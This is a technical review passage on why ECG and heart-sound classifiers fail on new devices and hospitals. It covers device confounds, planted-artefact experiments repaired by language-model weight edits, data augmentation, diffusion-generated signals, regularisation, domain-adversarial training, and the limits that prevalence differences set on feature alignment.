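**A classifier does not necessarily use the device information in its embeddings.** Within each diagnosis, a linear classifier could distinguish the two devices with an AUROC of 0.96 from ECGFounder's embeddings and 0.90 from CLEF-Small's. Yet the head built on CLEF-Small relied more than twice as heavily on the link between device and diagnosis as the one built on ECGFounder. A wider comparison of encoders across PTB-XL's sites also showed no simple relation between how much site information an encoder retained and how well it transferred. ECGFounder and another pretrained model, MERL,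 retained the most and had AUROCs of 0.859 and 0.874 on sites absent from the head's training data. An encoder trained only to fill in hidden parts of the signal retained almost none and scored 0.706. On a set of EEG tasks, by contrast, the encoders that retained the most information about the source tended to transfer worst.

The same caution applies to the decision tree that identified stethoscopes with 95.1% accuracy. This result shows that the sound contains information about the stethoscope, but not whether a disease classifier uses it.

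**In PTB-XL, the recording device is also linked to the recording period and the group of patients.** Hospitals replace machines over the years and use different ones in different departments. A head given each patient's age, sex and year of recording, but no ECG, had a G of 0.061, higher than ECGFounder's and about the same as CLEF-Small's. When the researchers kept only recordings from 1990 to 1999, ECGFounder's G fell to 0.014, 0.004 above that of the head without ECGs. Among ECGs whose labels a person had checked, its G was 0.002, below the threshold for reliance, although some combinations of device and diagnosis had very few recordings there.

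Mussabayeva and colleagues found that the classifiers used some difference between the two groups of recordings, but they do not claim that the electronics caused the effect. An ECG reflects age and sex, so part of that difference is physiological. The reversed condition is an artificial mix of existing recordings, and a real new hospital would differ in other ways.

### Artefacts planted in ECGs

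An experimenter who plants the shortcut knows exactly what the network should not be using. Varam, Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, did this with PTB-XL to find out whether a large language model could diagnose a failing ECG network and repair it by editing its weights. They added an artefact to 98% of the training ECGs that showed myocardial infarction (a heart attack, recent or old) and to 2% of the others. They trained a separate network with each of three artefacts:

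- mains hum
- a calibration pulse at the start of the recording
- a "muscle filter" that removes detail above about 20 Hz

A classifier that detected only the artefact would have a sensitivity and specificity of 98% on the training data, so learning the signs of infarction could improve performance only slightly. The researchers then simulated a second hospital by adding the artefact to a random half of the new ECGs. On these ECGs, the networks' AUROC for infarction was only 0.67 to 0.69. Adding or removing the artefact changed between 75% and 91% of their decisions about infarction.

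Varam and colleagues used only networks for which cleaning the new ECGs recovered less than 80% of the loss. A shortcut can still mislead a network after cleaning. If nearly every infarction recording in training contained hum, the network can treat a recording without hum as evidence against infarction.

The three language models were Claude Opus 5.5, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each received a network's 941,189 trained weights and a set of practice ECGs from the second hospital, 500 of them labeled. They were told that the network did worse at this hospital, especially on infarction, and that it should not rely on anything that did not come from the heart. The prompt contained no mention of hum, pulses or filters. The language models could run the network up to 30 times, on the practice ECGs or on signals they made up, and examine its internal activity. They could then change the weights,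 but not by gradient descent or any other repeated fitting.

Opus and GLM identified all three artefacts, which recordings contained them, and which part of the network responded to them. Opus said the muscle filter left the signal intact up to 21 Hz, halved it at 25 Hz and removed everything above 29 Hz. The true values were 20, 25 and 30 Hz. DeepSeek identified the hum and the pulse but not the filter. In a fourth case, the network had no planted shortcut and did worse only because the patients had more severe disease. None of the language models invented an artefact to explain that failure, although only Opus fully explained it.

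Their edits nearly eliminated the networks' dependence on the artefacts. The table gives the share of infarction decisions that the artefact could change:

| Artefact | Before | After Opus | After GLM | After DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains hum | 81% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Calibration pulse | 91% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Muscle filter | 75% | 2% | 3% | 14% |

On new ECGs from the simulated hospital, the AUROC for infarction rose to between 0.83 and 0.86 in every case except DeepSeek's edit for the muscle filter, which reached 0.79. The networks had evidently learned a good deal about infarction despite the shortcut, but the artefact had been overriding what they learned.

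With the same 500 labelled ECGs, the best edit for each artefact did slightly worse than the best conventional repair, falling short by 0.007 to 0.029. But some conventional repairs, such as further training on ECGs with the artefact added at random, require already knowing what the artefact is. The language models were therefore useful mainly for identifying the artefacts, after which ordinary training could do the repair.

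Each language model attempted each case only once, so it is unclear how reliably they would succeed. The planted shortcuts were also far stronger than most natural ones, with an odds ratio of about 2,400, compared with 11 for the PTB-XL devices and 27 for the difference between MIT and Dalian. Dalian's sensors are an exception, because equipment and diagnosis appear to match completely there. A weaker link would be harder to find because it would change fewer decisions and leave less evidence in the network.

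## Data augmentation and synthetic signals

Data augmentation means training on altered or synthetic copies of recordings. Varam and colleagues used it when they retrained a failing network on ECGs with the artefact added at random. An altered copy prepares a network for new equipment if it varies something that will also vary in use and the original diagnosis still holds for the copy.

### How an altered copy changes what a network learns

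The two-input murmur model from the discussion of underspecification shows why the choice of alteration matters. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the loudness of a murmur at 150 and 300 Hz, and the two are equal in every training recording. Suppose training minimises the squared error, and each copy has a random amount δ added at 300 Hz, with mean zero and variance σ². The average error is then

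error on the original recordings + w₂²σ²

The error on the originals depends only on w₁ + w₂, so training can remove the extra term without increasing that error by moving all the weight to 150 Hz. The stethoscope that weakens 300 Hz by 10 dB then no longer affects the score.

If the copies vary the level at 150 Hz instead, training moves all the weight to 300 Hz, and the new stethoscope lowers the score by the full 10. The wrong alteration can therefore be worse than none, and a test at the original clinic would not reveal the problem. Changing the level at both frequencies by the same amount, as a random volume change does, adds (w₁ + w₂)²σ², which favours neither frequency. Random volume changes alone would therefore not prepare this model for a stethoscope with a different frequency response.

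### Alterations that can make the label false

| Alteration | What it imitates | How it can make the label false |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or boosting a band | Another device's frequency response | Removes the frequencies that contain the murmur |
| Random gain | Volume setting, thickness of the chest wall | Changes ECG voltages that define a diagnosis |
| Time stretching | A faster or slower heart | Lengthens a normal QT interval past its limit |
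| Masking a stretch of time | A knock on the microphone | Hides the only abnormal beat |
| Masking a frequency band | Interference, or a band the device misses | Hides a high-pitched murmur |
| Background noise | A busy clinic | Imitates or hides a murmur |

*On the analysis of data augmentation methods* (Zhou, Chen and Chien, 2022) tested several ways of altering recordings from PhysioNet/CinC 2016. For each type of alteration, the researchers added one altered copy of every training recording and retrained a small convolutional network. The network's AUROC without any altered copies was 0.943.

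| Altered copies | Change in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram reversed in time | +0.013 | 0.007 to 0.018 |
| Masks in time and frequency | −0.010 | −0.020 to 0.002 |
| White noise at 0 dB | −0.011 | −0.023 to 0.001 |
| Changes of pitch and tempo | −0.018 | −0.031 to −0.004 |
| Spectrogram turned upside down | −0.023 | −0.037 to −0.008 |

Zhou and colleagues warn that added noise can mimic a murmur. A murmur is an extra sound between the heart sounds, and added noise also puts sound there, so a noisy copy of a normal recording may sound abnormal but keep the label "normal". Noise at 0 dB would also mask most murmurs in copies of abnormal recordings. The warning is valid, but the experiment tested only this extreme level, and the fall in AUROC could be due to chance. Milder noise is less likely to make the label wrong, and it improved some performance measures when Ladislaus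 and colleagues retrained murmur detectors with it.

Zhou and colleagues also made extreme changes to pitch and tempo. They shifted the pitch by up to ten semitones, which moves a 200 Hz murmur to as low as 112 Hz or as high as 356 Hz. They changed the length of recordings by a factor of 0.5 to 2, so a heart rate of 75 beats per minute could become 150 or 38. They suggest that many of these copies were unlike any real heart sound.

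Reversing the recordings was the only one of these alterations that clearly helped, although no heart or stethoscope produces a reversed recording. Zhou and colleagues argue that a murmur remains detectable when played backwards because its presence matters more than its timing. The reversed copies probably made it harder for the network to memorise individual recordings. This helps within one collection, which is all the experiment tested, but gives no particular reason to expect better results with another stethoscope.

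Compression is a more realistic distortion, because a phone app may compress a recording before sending it. Mishra, Yip and Chng (2023), in *Codec Data Augmentation for Time-domain Heart Sound Classification*, added three heavily compressed copies of each training clip in the Yaseen set. The error rate fell from 1.63% to 0.57% on compressed clips and from 0.8% to 0.2% on the originals, which on 1,000 clips is a drop from eight errors to two. This suggests that a network can adapt to a known distortion, but the team did not test the network on another dataset.

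### Seven methods on unseen databases

Koike and colleagues ran an early test of augmentation by leaving out each of the PhysioNet/CinC 2016 databases in turn. They used a network pretrained to recognise everyday sounds and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

The table gives the mean balanced accuracy over all six databases, and then without Thessaloniki, which has only 31 recordings.

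| Method | What it imitates | All six | Without Thessaloniki |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| Frequency masking | Machine noise in one band | 60.4% | 57.2% |
| Standardising the spectrogram | (removes differences instead) | 59.3% | 56.9% |
| Time masking | A knock on the microphone | 58.8% | 55.4% |
| Erasing a random rectangle | A brief background noise | 58.6% | 56.0% |
| Random gain | Another sensor setting or position | 57.8% | 55.6% |
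| Random five-second excerpt | Another starting moment | 56.7% | 56.1% |
| Slow changes in loudness | Breathing | 56.2% | 54.5% |
| All of them | | 59.2% | 57.6% |

Using all the methods together raised balanced accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, less than frequency masking did alone. Standardisation, which creates no new copies, did about as well as the combination. The combination may have helped less partly because it applied each method with a probability of only 0.1, which would leave about half of the training clips unaltered.

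The ranking is fragile because it depends on Thessaloniki, which has only seven normal recordings, so misclassifying one lowers balanced accuracy there by 7 points. Without that database, the full combination scores slightly higher than frequency masking. It still seems plausible that frequency masking helps more than random gain, since stethoscopes differ in frequency response and the two-input model predicts the same order.

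The paper's summary reports that the full combination improved both sensitivity and specificity, but its specificity column conflicts with its other results. The column lists 95.6% for Dalian, whereas the confusion matrix shows that the network correctly classified only 36.6% of normal recordings. The column closely matches the share of recordings classified as normal that really were normal, which is a different measure. The balanced accuracies and confusion matrices imply that mean sensitivity rose from 35.2% to 51.6% while mean specificity fell from about 77% to 67%. Much of the apparent gain in sensitivity therefore came from classifying more recordings as abnormal.

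### Alterations for self-supervised learning

Augmentation has a larger role in contrastive learning, a kind of pretraining that needs no diagnoses. Ballas, Papapanagiotou and Diou (2023), in *Which Augmentation Should I Use?*, compared about 150 combinations of alterations for heart sounds. Their method has three steps:

1. Make two differently altered copies of each five-second window in a batch.
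2. Train an encoder to match each copy with its partner among all the copies in the batch.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its output, using labelled recordings.

If zᵢ and zⱼ are the encoder's outputs for two copies of the same window, the loss in the second step is

−log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ) / τ)]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over every other copy in the batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss is small when partners have similar outputs and unrelated windows do not. Training therefore tends to make the encoder insensitive to whatever the alterations change, including signs of disease if an alteration removes them.

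Ballas and colleagues trained classifiers on CirCor and tested them on PhysioNet/CinC 2016. They measured the effect of each alteration with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the mean scores with and without the alteration, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Alteration | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Reversing and inverting the waveform together, half the time | 1.80 |
| Low-pass filter at 250, 500 or 750 Hz | 1.26 to 1.33 |
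| Gain between 1 and 1.5 | 0.21 |
| Noise, by strength (weak, medium, strong) | −0.24, 0.12, −0.33 |
| Reversing alone, or inverting alone | about 0 |
| High-pass filter at 250, 500 or 750 Hz | −0.21, −0.11, −0.47 |
| Gain between 0.5 and 2 | −0.40 |

The filter results make physical sense. A low-pass filter imitates a stethoscope that responds weakly at high frequencies, where much of the content is noise. A high-pass filter at 750 Hz removes nearly all of the heart sound, so the encoder has to match copies by their noise. Reversing and inverting the signal together had the largest effect, which is harder to explain because neither had any effect alone.

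The scores behind these effect sizes are a bigger problem. The best pretrained network in this test had an accuracy of 75.0% and an F1 of 85.7%. If a fraction p of the windows belong to the more common class, a classifier that always chooses that class has an accuracy of p and an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). With p = 0.750, that F1 is also 85.7%, so the network identified virtually none of the rarer class. In the opposite direction, pretraining raised accuracy on CirCor from 49.9% to 70.5%, but about three quarters of CirCor's public recordings have no murmur, so always answering "normal" would be more accurate.

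Ballas and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of greater robustness, but the effect sizes may instead reflect which alterations push a network towards the more common answer. Balanced accuracy would have been a better basis for choosing alterations. Most of the encoders had also trained on unlabelled recordings from the dataset used for testing, and their advantage over ordinary training shrank when the researchers left those recordings out.

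### Heart sounds from diffusion models

Altered copies still come from the same patients. A diffusion model can generate new recordings instead. Its training mixes a real recording x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

As the step number t rises, aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until only noise remains. A network learns to estimate the noise ε from xₜ and the label. To generate a sound, software starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the estimated noise.

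A generative model learns to imitate its training recordings, so it has no information about a stethoscope that none of them used. It can vary the heartbeats, but it can't produce recording conditions beyond those in the training data. Each generated sound must also match its label.

Bao and colleagues checked the labels of 1,000 generated four-second clips with a classifier trained on real PhysioNet/CinC 2016 recordings. The classifier recognised 95.2% of the "normal" clips but only 70.4% of the "abnormal" ones, compared with 87.4% of real abnormal clips. Some of the generated abnormal clips had probably lost the signs of disease, so a network trained on them would learn from false labels. In a smaller comparison, the generated clips also had a less regular rhythm and more sudden spikes than real ones.

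Two cardiologists judged 85% and 80% of 20 generated clips, respectively, to be plausible heart sounds, against 95% of the real ones. But they recognised only two and one of the ten generated abnormal clips as abnormal, and only five and three of 20 real abnormal clips, so the four-second clips were too short for them to check the labels. Bao and colleagues add that selecting the most plausible clips could remove faint murmurs along with the artefacts. They do not present their results as evidence that synthetic sounds help a classifier generalise.

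### Training on one database and testing on six others

Abbott and colleagues at Curtin University tested a classifier trained partly on generated sounds. Of the six PhysioNet/CinC 2016 databases, they used only the MIT database (training-a) for training, then tested on the other five and on recordings from a wearable vest. The vest recordings came from 105 people, some with coronary artery disease, and were made in a clinic with background noise and with imperfectly placed sensors.

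The classifier was a convolutional network pretrained on photographs. It analysed spectrograms of 1.5-second fragments and averaged the results for each person. One version used only sound, and another used both sound and ECG.

To make altered copies of the sounds, the researchers applied these changes at random:

- remixing steady tones and brief clicks in new proportions (75% of copies)
- slow changes in loudness, much like those from breathing (75%)
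- hospital noise taken from another dataset (50%)
- boosting random frequency bands (25%)
- stretching by 0.4% or 0.6% (25%)
- weak random noise, at two points in the process (7.5% each)

The frequency boosts and hospital noise imitate changes that a new clinic might bring. The stretching is too slight to matter, since it changes a heart rate of 75 beats per minute by less than half a beat. Remixing could make the label wrong, because it discards sound that is neither a steady tone nor a click. The researchers call this sound "textured noise", but turbulent blood flow can sound like that too.

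They also trained two diffusion models, WaveGrad and DiffWave, to generate heart sounds that match an ECG. The MIT database is the only one of the six with both signals, so the models learned from its recordings alone. They then gave the models ECGs from a large collection of wearable recordings and generated sounds for 3,200 artificial patients, 800 of them abnormal. They paired abnormal ECGs with abnormal sounds, although many people with an irregular rhythm have no murmur.

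On held-out MIT recordings, balanced accuracy rose from 89.4% to 93.5% for the network with both signals and from 56.0% to 80.2% for the sound-only network. On the other data, the results were as follows, with the figures before and after augmentation:

| Test data | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training-b (Aalborg) | 50.7% → 53.1% | 99.0% → 87.5% | 2.3% → 18.7% | 0.040 → 0.066 |
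| training-c (Thessaloniki) | 47.9% → 74.4% | 95.8% → 91.7% | 0% → 57.1% | −0.099 → 0.517 |
| training-d (Haute Alsace) | 48.5% → 52.0% | 82.1% → 92.9% | 14.8% → 11.1% | −0.041 → 0.069 |
| training-e (Dalian) | 65.8% → 86.0% | 96.2% → 88.5% | 35.5% → 83.5% | 0.192 → 0.489 |
| training-f (Shiraz) | 58.6% → 60.1% | 73.5% → 26.5% | 43.8% → 93.8% | 0.162 → 0.282 |
| Vest, sound only | 50.2% → 51.6% | 98.3% → 96.6% | 2.2% → 6.5% | 0.017 → 0.073 |
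| Vest, sound and ECG | 50.2% → 57.0% | 98.3% → 96.6% | 2.2% → 17.4% | 0.017 → 0.237 |

(The paper prints 74.7% for Thessaloniki after augmentation, but its sensitivity and specificity average 74.4%.)

Balanced accuracy and MCC rose in every row, but the sound-only network remained close to chance on Aalborg, Haute Alsace and the vest. The large gain on Thessaloniki depends on correctly classifying four of its seven normal recordings instead of none.

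**The largest gain in accuracy came from Dalian, where the type of sensor may indicate the diagnosis.** Accuracy there rose from 40.9% to 84.0%, though calling every recording normal would give 91.5%. If augmentation changed how the network scored recordings from one kind of sensor, the change would look like better detection of disease, even though the network never trained on Dalian recordings and so could not have learned the link between sensor and diagnosis that Humayun and colleagues described. Dalian was also the only database where Koike and colleagues' combination significantly improved balanced accuracy.

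On the Shiraz recordings, augmentation reduced the network's sensitivity from 73.5% to 26.5%, so it detected nine of 34 abnormal recordings instead of 25. Specificity more than doubled, so balanced accuracy still rose slightly. A different cut-off might have restored the sensitivity, but without AUROCs it is unclear how much specificity would have been lost. The augmented network could be the worse choice for a screening programme because it missed far more disease.

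Before augmentation, the sound-only network's specificity was only 20.8% on held-out recordings from its own database. It had barely learned to recognise normal hearts, so part of its improvement on other recordings may simply reflect more successful training. The network that used both signals was much stronger before augmentation, and its balanced accuracy on recordings from the vest rose by 6.8 points to a still poor 57.0%.

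**The augmented networks also trained for much longer.** They trained for 144 epochs (passes through the data), while the original networks trained for 10. Half of the 144 epochs used 30 alterations of the original data, so the difference in training steps was even larger. The combined procedure improved the scores, but the longer training may account for some of the improvement. A fair comparison would train a network on the original recordings for the same number of steps. The experiment also has no separate results for altered and generated sounds, so it is unclear whether the diffusion models contributed anything.

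The Curtin group's follow-up, *Scaling to Multimodal and Multichannel Heart Sound Classification* (Marocchi, Fynn and colleagues, 2025), has a similar problem. It adapted Wav2Vec 2.0, a large speech network, to heart sounds. With augmentation, balanced accuracy rose from 86.4% to 93.1% on PhysioNet/CinC 2016 and from 61.7% to 72.0% on a larger set of vest recordings. On the MIT database, where the network flagged nearly everyone without augmentation, it rose from 51.0% to 84.9%. However, the researchers tuned the training settings on the augmented data and used different settings for the baseline. Every test also used held-out data from the same dataset as the training data, so the results do not show whether the gains carry over to new recording conditions.

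### Synthetic ECGs for rare conditions

Synthetic ECGs are most useful when real examples are scarce. *High-Fidelity Synthetic ECG Generation via Mel-Spectrogram Informed Diffusion Training* (2025) reports that adding generated ECGs to a complete real dataset gave only marginal gains, which soon levelled off.

A simulator can draw on medical knowledge that a small dataset lacks. Nonaka and Seita (2026), in *Boosting ECG Classification Performance by Pre-training with Synthesized Data*, built each heartbeat as a sum of five bell-shaped curves, one for each of the P, Q, R, S and T waves:

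x(t) = Σ a_w exp[−½((t − μ_w) / σ_w)²]

For each wave w, a_w sets the height, μ_w the timing and σ_w the width. The simulator varies these numbers between recordings and, by smaller amounts, between beats. It then applies simple rules to simulate the signs of a disease. For atrial flutter, for example, it omits the P wave and adds a repeating sawtooth.

Pretraining ten kinds of network on simulated ECGs before training them on real ones from PTB-XL improved average performance for three of four abnormalities, and the benefit was greater with fewer real examples. The largest average gain in F1, 33.2%, was for atrial flutter, which had only 35 real training examples. However, simulated ECGs could not replace real ones. The best flutter detector trained only on simulations had an F1 of 0.125, compared with 0.903 for the best one trained on real ECGs. The flutter results are imprecise because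 the test set contained only 12 cases. All the real ECGs came from PTB-XL, so the experiment did not test whether the benefit carries over to other datasets.

In *SimAuthor*, Wang, Piao and colleagues (2026) include a test on an outside dataset, which most of this work lacks. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write a program that simulates ECGs of a given disease. The model revised the program across 100 attempts, using reports of how the simulated ECGs differed from a small set of real recordings. The two ECG conditions were long QT syndrome, in which the heart takes too long to recover after each beat, and Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome. PTB-XL has only 118 recordings of the first and 80 of the second.

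The researchers then trained a simple classifier on PTB-XL in three ways: with real ECGs alone, with 300 conventionally altered copies of diseased ECGs, and with 300 simulated ones. They tested it on other PTB-XL patients and on Chapman–Shaoxing, a Chinese collection. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve.

| Training data | Long QT, PTB-XL | Long QT, Chapman–Shaoxing | WPW, PTB-XL | WPW, Chapman–Shaoxing |
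|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ECGs only | 0.406 | 0.633 | 0.857 | 0.691 |
| With altered copies | 0.405 | 0.642 | 0.810 | 0.733 |
| With simulated ECGs | 0.404 | 0.747 | 0.861 | 0.804 |

The simulated ECGs made almost no difference on PTB-XL but raised the area under the curve by 0.11 for both conditions on the Chinese collection. A developer who tested only on PTB-XL would have seen no reason to use them. Testing only on PTB-XL would also have been misleading for the altered copies, which lowered the result for Wolff-Parkinson-White on that dataset but raised it on the Chinese collection.

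The simulators probably helped by varying the heartbeat and the recording process in ways that a few dozen real patients could not. This comparison is the best evidence here for synthetic signals under new recording conditions, because both kinds of augmentation added the same number of examples and used the same type of classifier. However, it covers only two conditions and one outside dataset. The classifier also used ECGFounder's embeddings, which the researchers had used to score the simulated ECGs while the simulators were being written. The gain might be smaller with a network that was not used to develop the simulators.

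## Regularisation and training for invariance

Augmentation changes the recordings a network trains on, whereas regularisation and invariance training change the training objective. Regularisation discourages the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Invariance training penalises features that differ between recording sources, so it requires each recording to be labelled with its source.

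### Four common regularisers

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over n recordings. Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the network's weights:

J(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) + α Σ wⱼ²

Here ℓ is the loss on one recording, f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss.

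Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, so the network learns to rely less on any single value. Early stopping ends training once performance on held-out validation recordings stops improving. Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.95 and 0.05, so training no longer rewards near-certain predictions. *Bridging Performance Gaps for ECG Foundation Models* (2025) also explores stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random during training.

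A small example shows how weight decay limits memorisation. The label y is +1 for abnormal and −1 for normal, the loss is the squared error, and the weight decay coefficient α is 0.1. For a model with one input x, the best weight is the average of xy divided by the sum of α and the average of x².

Suppose a cough occurs in only one of 100 training recordings, and that recording is abnormal. An input that is 1 for the cough and 0 otherwise gets a weight of 1 without weight decay, but only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1) = 0.09 with a weight decay penalty of 0.1. The penalty therefore reduces what the model memorises about that patient by 91%.

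### Why a penalty can favour a shortcut

Suppose one stethoscope recorded all the abnormal hearts and another recorded all the normal ones. An input of +1 for the first and −1 for the second gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91. The penalty shrinks the weight by only 9%, because this shortcut predicts the correct label for every recording.

Suppose the model also has an input for a murmur. The murmur matches the diagnosis just as well, but it is faint, so its values are only +0.3 and −0.3. Training with both inputs gives a weight of 0.84 to the stethoscope and 0.25 to the murmur. Each weight is multiplied by its input, so the stethoscope supplies 92% of the score. If a new hospital used the two stethoscopes the other way round, the model would get every diagnosis wrong.

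The penalty favours the stethoscope because a stronger input needs a smaller weight for the same fit. Rescaling the two inputs to the same size would remove the advantage here, but a deep network builds its own features, and nobody knows in advance which ones to rescale.

Dropout can have a similar bias. If the stethoscope affects ten internal values and the murmur affects one, randomly dropping half the values hides the stethoscope in about one training step in 1,000 but the murmur in about half of all steps. Early stopping cannot detect the shortcut if the validation recordings also contain it.

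Regularisation can still help with some shifts. In the earlier model that measures a murmur at 150 and 300 Hz, weight decay gives the two frequencies equal weight. This halves the effect of a stethoscope that weakens 300 Hz, compared with relying on that frequency alone. Relying only on 150 Hz would be better, but the training data contain no evidence for that choice.

Very few published ECG or PCG experiments compare networks trained with and without a regulariser on outside data. Kutlu and Çolak used mild label smoothing for all their deep networks, which still lost accuracy, but they did not train the same networks without it. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) tested dropout on another kind of medical data, using rates from 0 to 0.65 in three networks that predict survival from 4,912 measurements on each of 295 patients. Dropout helped in most settings, and the best rate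 depended on the network and on how the researchers chose between models. All the patients came from one dataset, so the result supports using dropout to reduce overfitting but does not show whether it helps when the data come from a new source.

### Using information about the source

Domain-adversarial training penalises source information directly. It divides the network into three parts: a feature extractor, a diagnosis classifier and a source classifier. The two classifiers both receive the extracted features. Training has two goals:

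- The feature extractor and diagnosis classifier minimise L_diagnosis − λ·L_source.
- The source classifier minimises L_source.

L_source is large when the source classifier cannot identify where a recording came from, so the minus sign favours features that hide the source. The constant λ sets the weight of this goal relative to diagnosis. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) achieves both goals in a single training run by placing a gradient reversal layer between the features and the source classifier. The layer passes the features through unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the gradient by −λ, so the features are updated to make the source harder to recognise.

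Only L_diagnosis needs diagnoses, so a developer can include unlabelled recordings from the new hospital in L_source. This is called unsupervised domain adaptation. Without recordings from the new hospital, the method can only reduce the differences between the training sources in its features, which may or may not suit an unseen source. Training for an unseen source is a harder problem, called domain generalisation.

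Feature alignment replaces the source classifier with a fixed measure of the difference between sources. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a study of intensive-care data, describes CORAL, which penalises differences between sources in how the network's features vary together (their covariances). Another measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is small when the features of recordings from different sources are, on average, about as similar as those of recordings from the same source.

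Worst-group training, also called GroupDRO, leaves the features free to differ. It minimises the largest loss among the training sources:

minimise over w: max over sources g of L_g(w)

In the PhysioNet/CinC 2016 collection, worst-group training would stop Dalian from dominating through its size alone. It would not remove the shortcut within Dalian, where recognising the sensor already gives a low loss. Training might focus mostly on Aalborg, where the disease is hard to hear. A large network can also memorise every source, which brings all the training losses close to zero and leaves no worst group to improve. There is little evidence on how worst-group training performs on ECG or heart sounds.

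Source labels can also determine which recordings share a training batch. Humayun and colleagues proposed balancing each small batch across sources, so that no source dominates an update. Contrastive pretraining may need single-source batches instead, because in a mixed batch the encoder can tell recordings apart partly by their source. *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2025) therefore fills each batch with ECGs from a single cohort, and reports better results on outside cohorts.

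### What the error bound requires

The usual justification for alignment is a bound that Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, credit to Ben-David and colleagues. Let S be the training source, T the new source and h a classifier. Leaving out a term for the limited number of recordings, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + ε*

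- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the classifier's error rates on the new source and the training source.
- d(S, T) measures how different the two sources look to classifiers of the same kind as h. Any two such classifiers disagree on some share of the recordings from S and some share of those from T. The largest possible gap between these shares, doubled, is d.
- ε* is the lowest total error, on S and T added together, that any one classifier of this kind can achieve.

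The bound holds because h can be wrong on a new recording only if the best joint classifier is also wrong or disagrees with h. The distance d limits how much more often the two classifiers can disagree on T than on S.

Developers can estimate the first term from labelled training data and the second from unlabelled recordings from both sources. Adversarial training is meant to reduce both terms. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that the third term depends on diagnoses from the new source, so developers cannot measure it in practice. Alignment can increase this third term without anyone noticing.

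Zhao and colleagues show this with a single measurement x. In the training source, x is spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the positive cases are those above −0.5. In the new source, x is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the positive cases are those below 1.5. A rule that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive is correct for both sources. Aligning the sources by adding 1 to the training values and subtracting 1 from the new ones spreads both evenly from 0 to 1, so d is zero. But the positive cases are now in the upper half of the training source and the lower half of the new one. After alignment, any rule classifies each value correctly in one source and wrongly in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 1.

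Aligning features can match healthy cases from the training source to diseased cases from the new source, and unlabelled data cannot rule this out. Low error on the training source and perfectly matched features therefore do not guarantee low error on the new source.

### The limit set by prevalence

Half the cases are positive in both sources in that example. When prevalence differs, alignment has a further cost that is easy to derive.

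Suppose a share π of the recordings at a site are abnormal and a model flags a share q. False alarms raise q and missed cases lower it, so q = π + false alarms − missed cases, with each counted as a share of all recordings. The error rate is the sum of false alarms and missed cases, so it is at least |π − q|. If the model flags the same share at sites A and B, then

error at A + error at B ≥ |π_A − q| + |π_B − q| ≥ |π_A − π_B|

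*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this for models that must make positive predictions at the same rate in two social groups. The result applies equally to two hospitals, because if the features have the same distribution at both, a classifier with one cut-off must flag the same share of recordings at each.

In the PhysioNet/CinC 2016 collection, 71.4% of the recordings from MIT are abnormal, but only 8.5% of those from Dalian. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 0.63, and at least one of them must be 0.31 or more. The table shows the lowest possible error rates for three choices of q:

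| Share flagged at both sites | Lowest error, MIT | Lowest error, Dalian |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 62.8% (misses 88% of abnormal recordings) | 0% |
| 40% | 31.4% | 31.5% |
| 71.4% | 0% | 62.8% (flags 69% of normal recordings) |

The earlier rule, which identifies the database and always outputs its more common label, has error rates of 28.6% and 8.5%, a total of 0.37. Forcing perfect alignment on these two databases would therefore make a classifier perform worse on them than this crude shortcut, although the shortcut would be useless at a third hospital.

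Partial alignment lowers the minimum total error. If the flagged shares differ by 0.2, the errors must add up to at least 0.43. Using a different cut-off at each site would also let the flagged shares differ. Matching features within each diagnosis is more direct, so that normal recordings from MIT resemble normal ones from Dalian, and likewise for abnormal ones. A perfect classifier satisfies this condition whatever the prevalence. This matching is feasible when every source has labels, but recordings from an unlabelled hospital would first need estimated diagnoses. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align features without allowing for differences in prevalence "fundamentally flawed".

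Zhao and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this limit when they applied adversarial training to images of handwritten and printed digits. The share of each digit differed between datasets. In all four tests, accuracy on the new dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the training dataset kept rising.

However, prevalence does not explain every result. About 25% of the recordings in Kutlu and Çolak's training set counted as abnormal, compared with 20.5% in PhysioNet/CinC 2016 and 80% in Yaseen. The limit is much stricter for Yaseen, yet adversarial training raised AUROC there and lowered it on PhysioNet/CinC 2016. Their alignment was probably far from perfect, and AUROC measures ranking rather than errors at one cut-off.

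The limit is most severe when each source contains only one diagnosis. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Domain-Adversarial Pretrained Encoder for ECG-Based Chagas Disease Screening*. Chagas disease is a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. All 1,631 positive ECGs came from the Brazilian SaMi-Trop collection, and all 21,799 negative ECGs came from PTB-XL. The difference in prevalence between the sources is 1, so perfect alignment would limit balanced accuracy on the training data to 50%.

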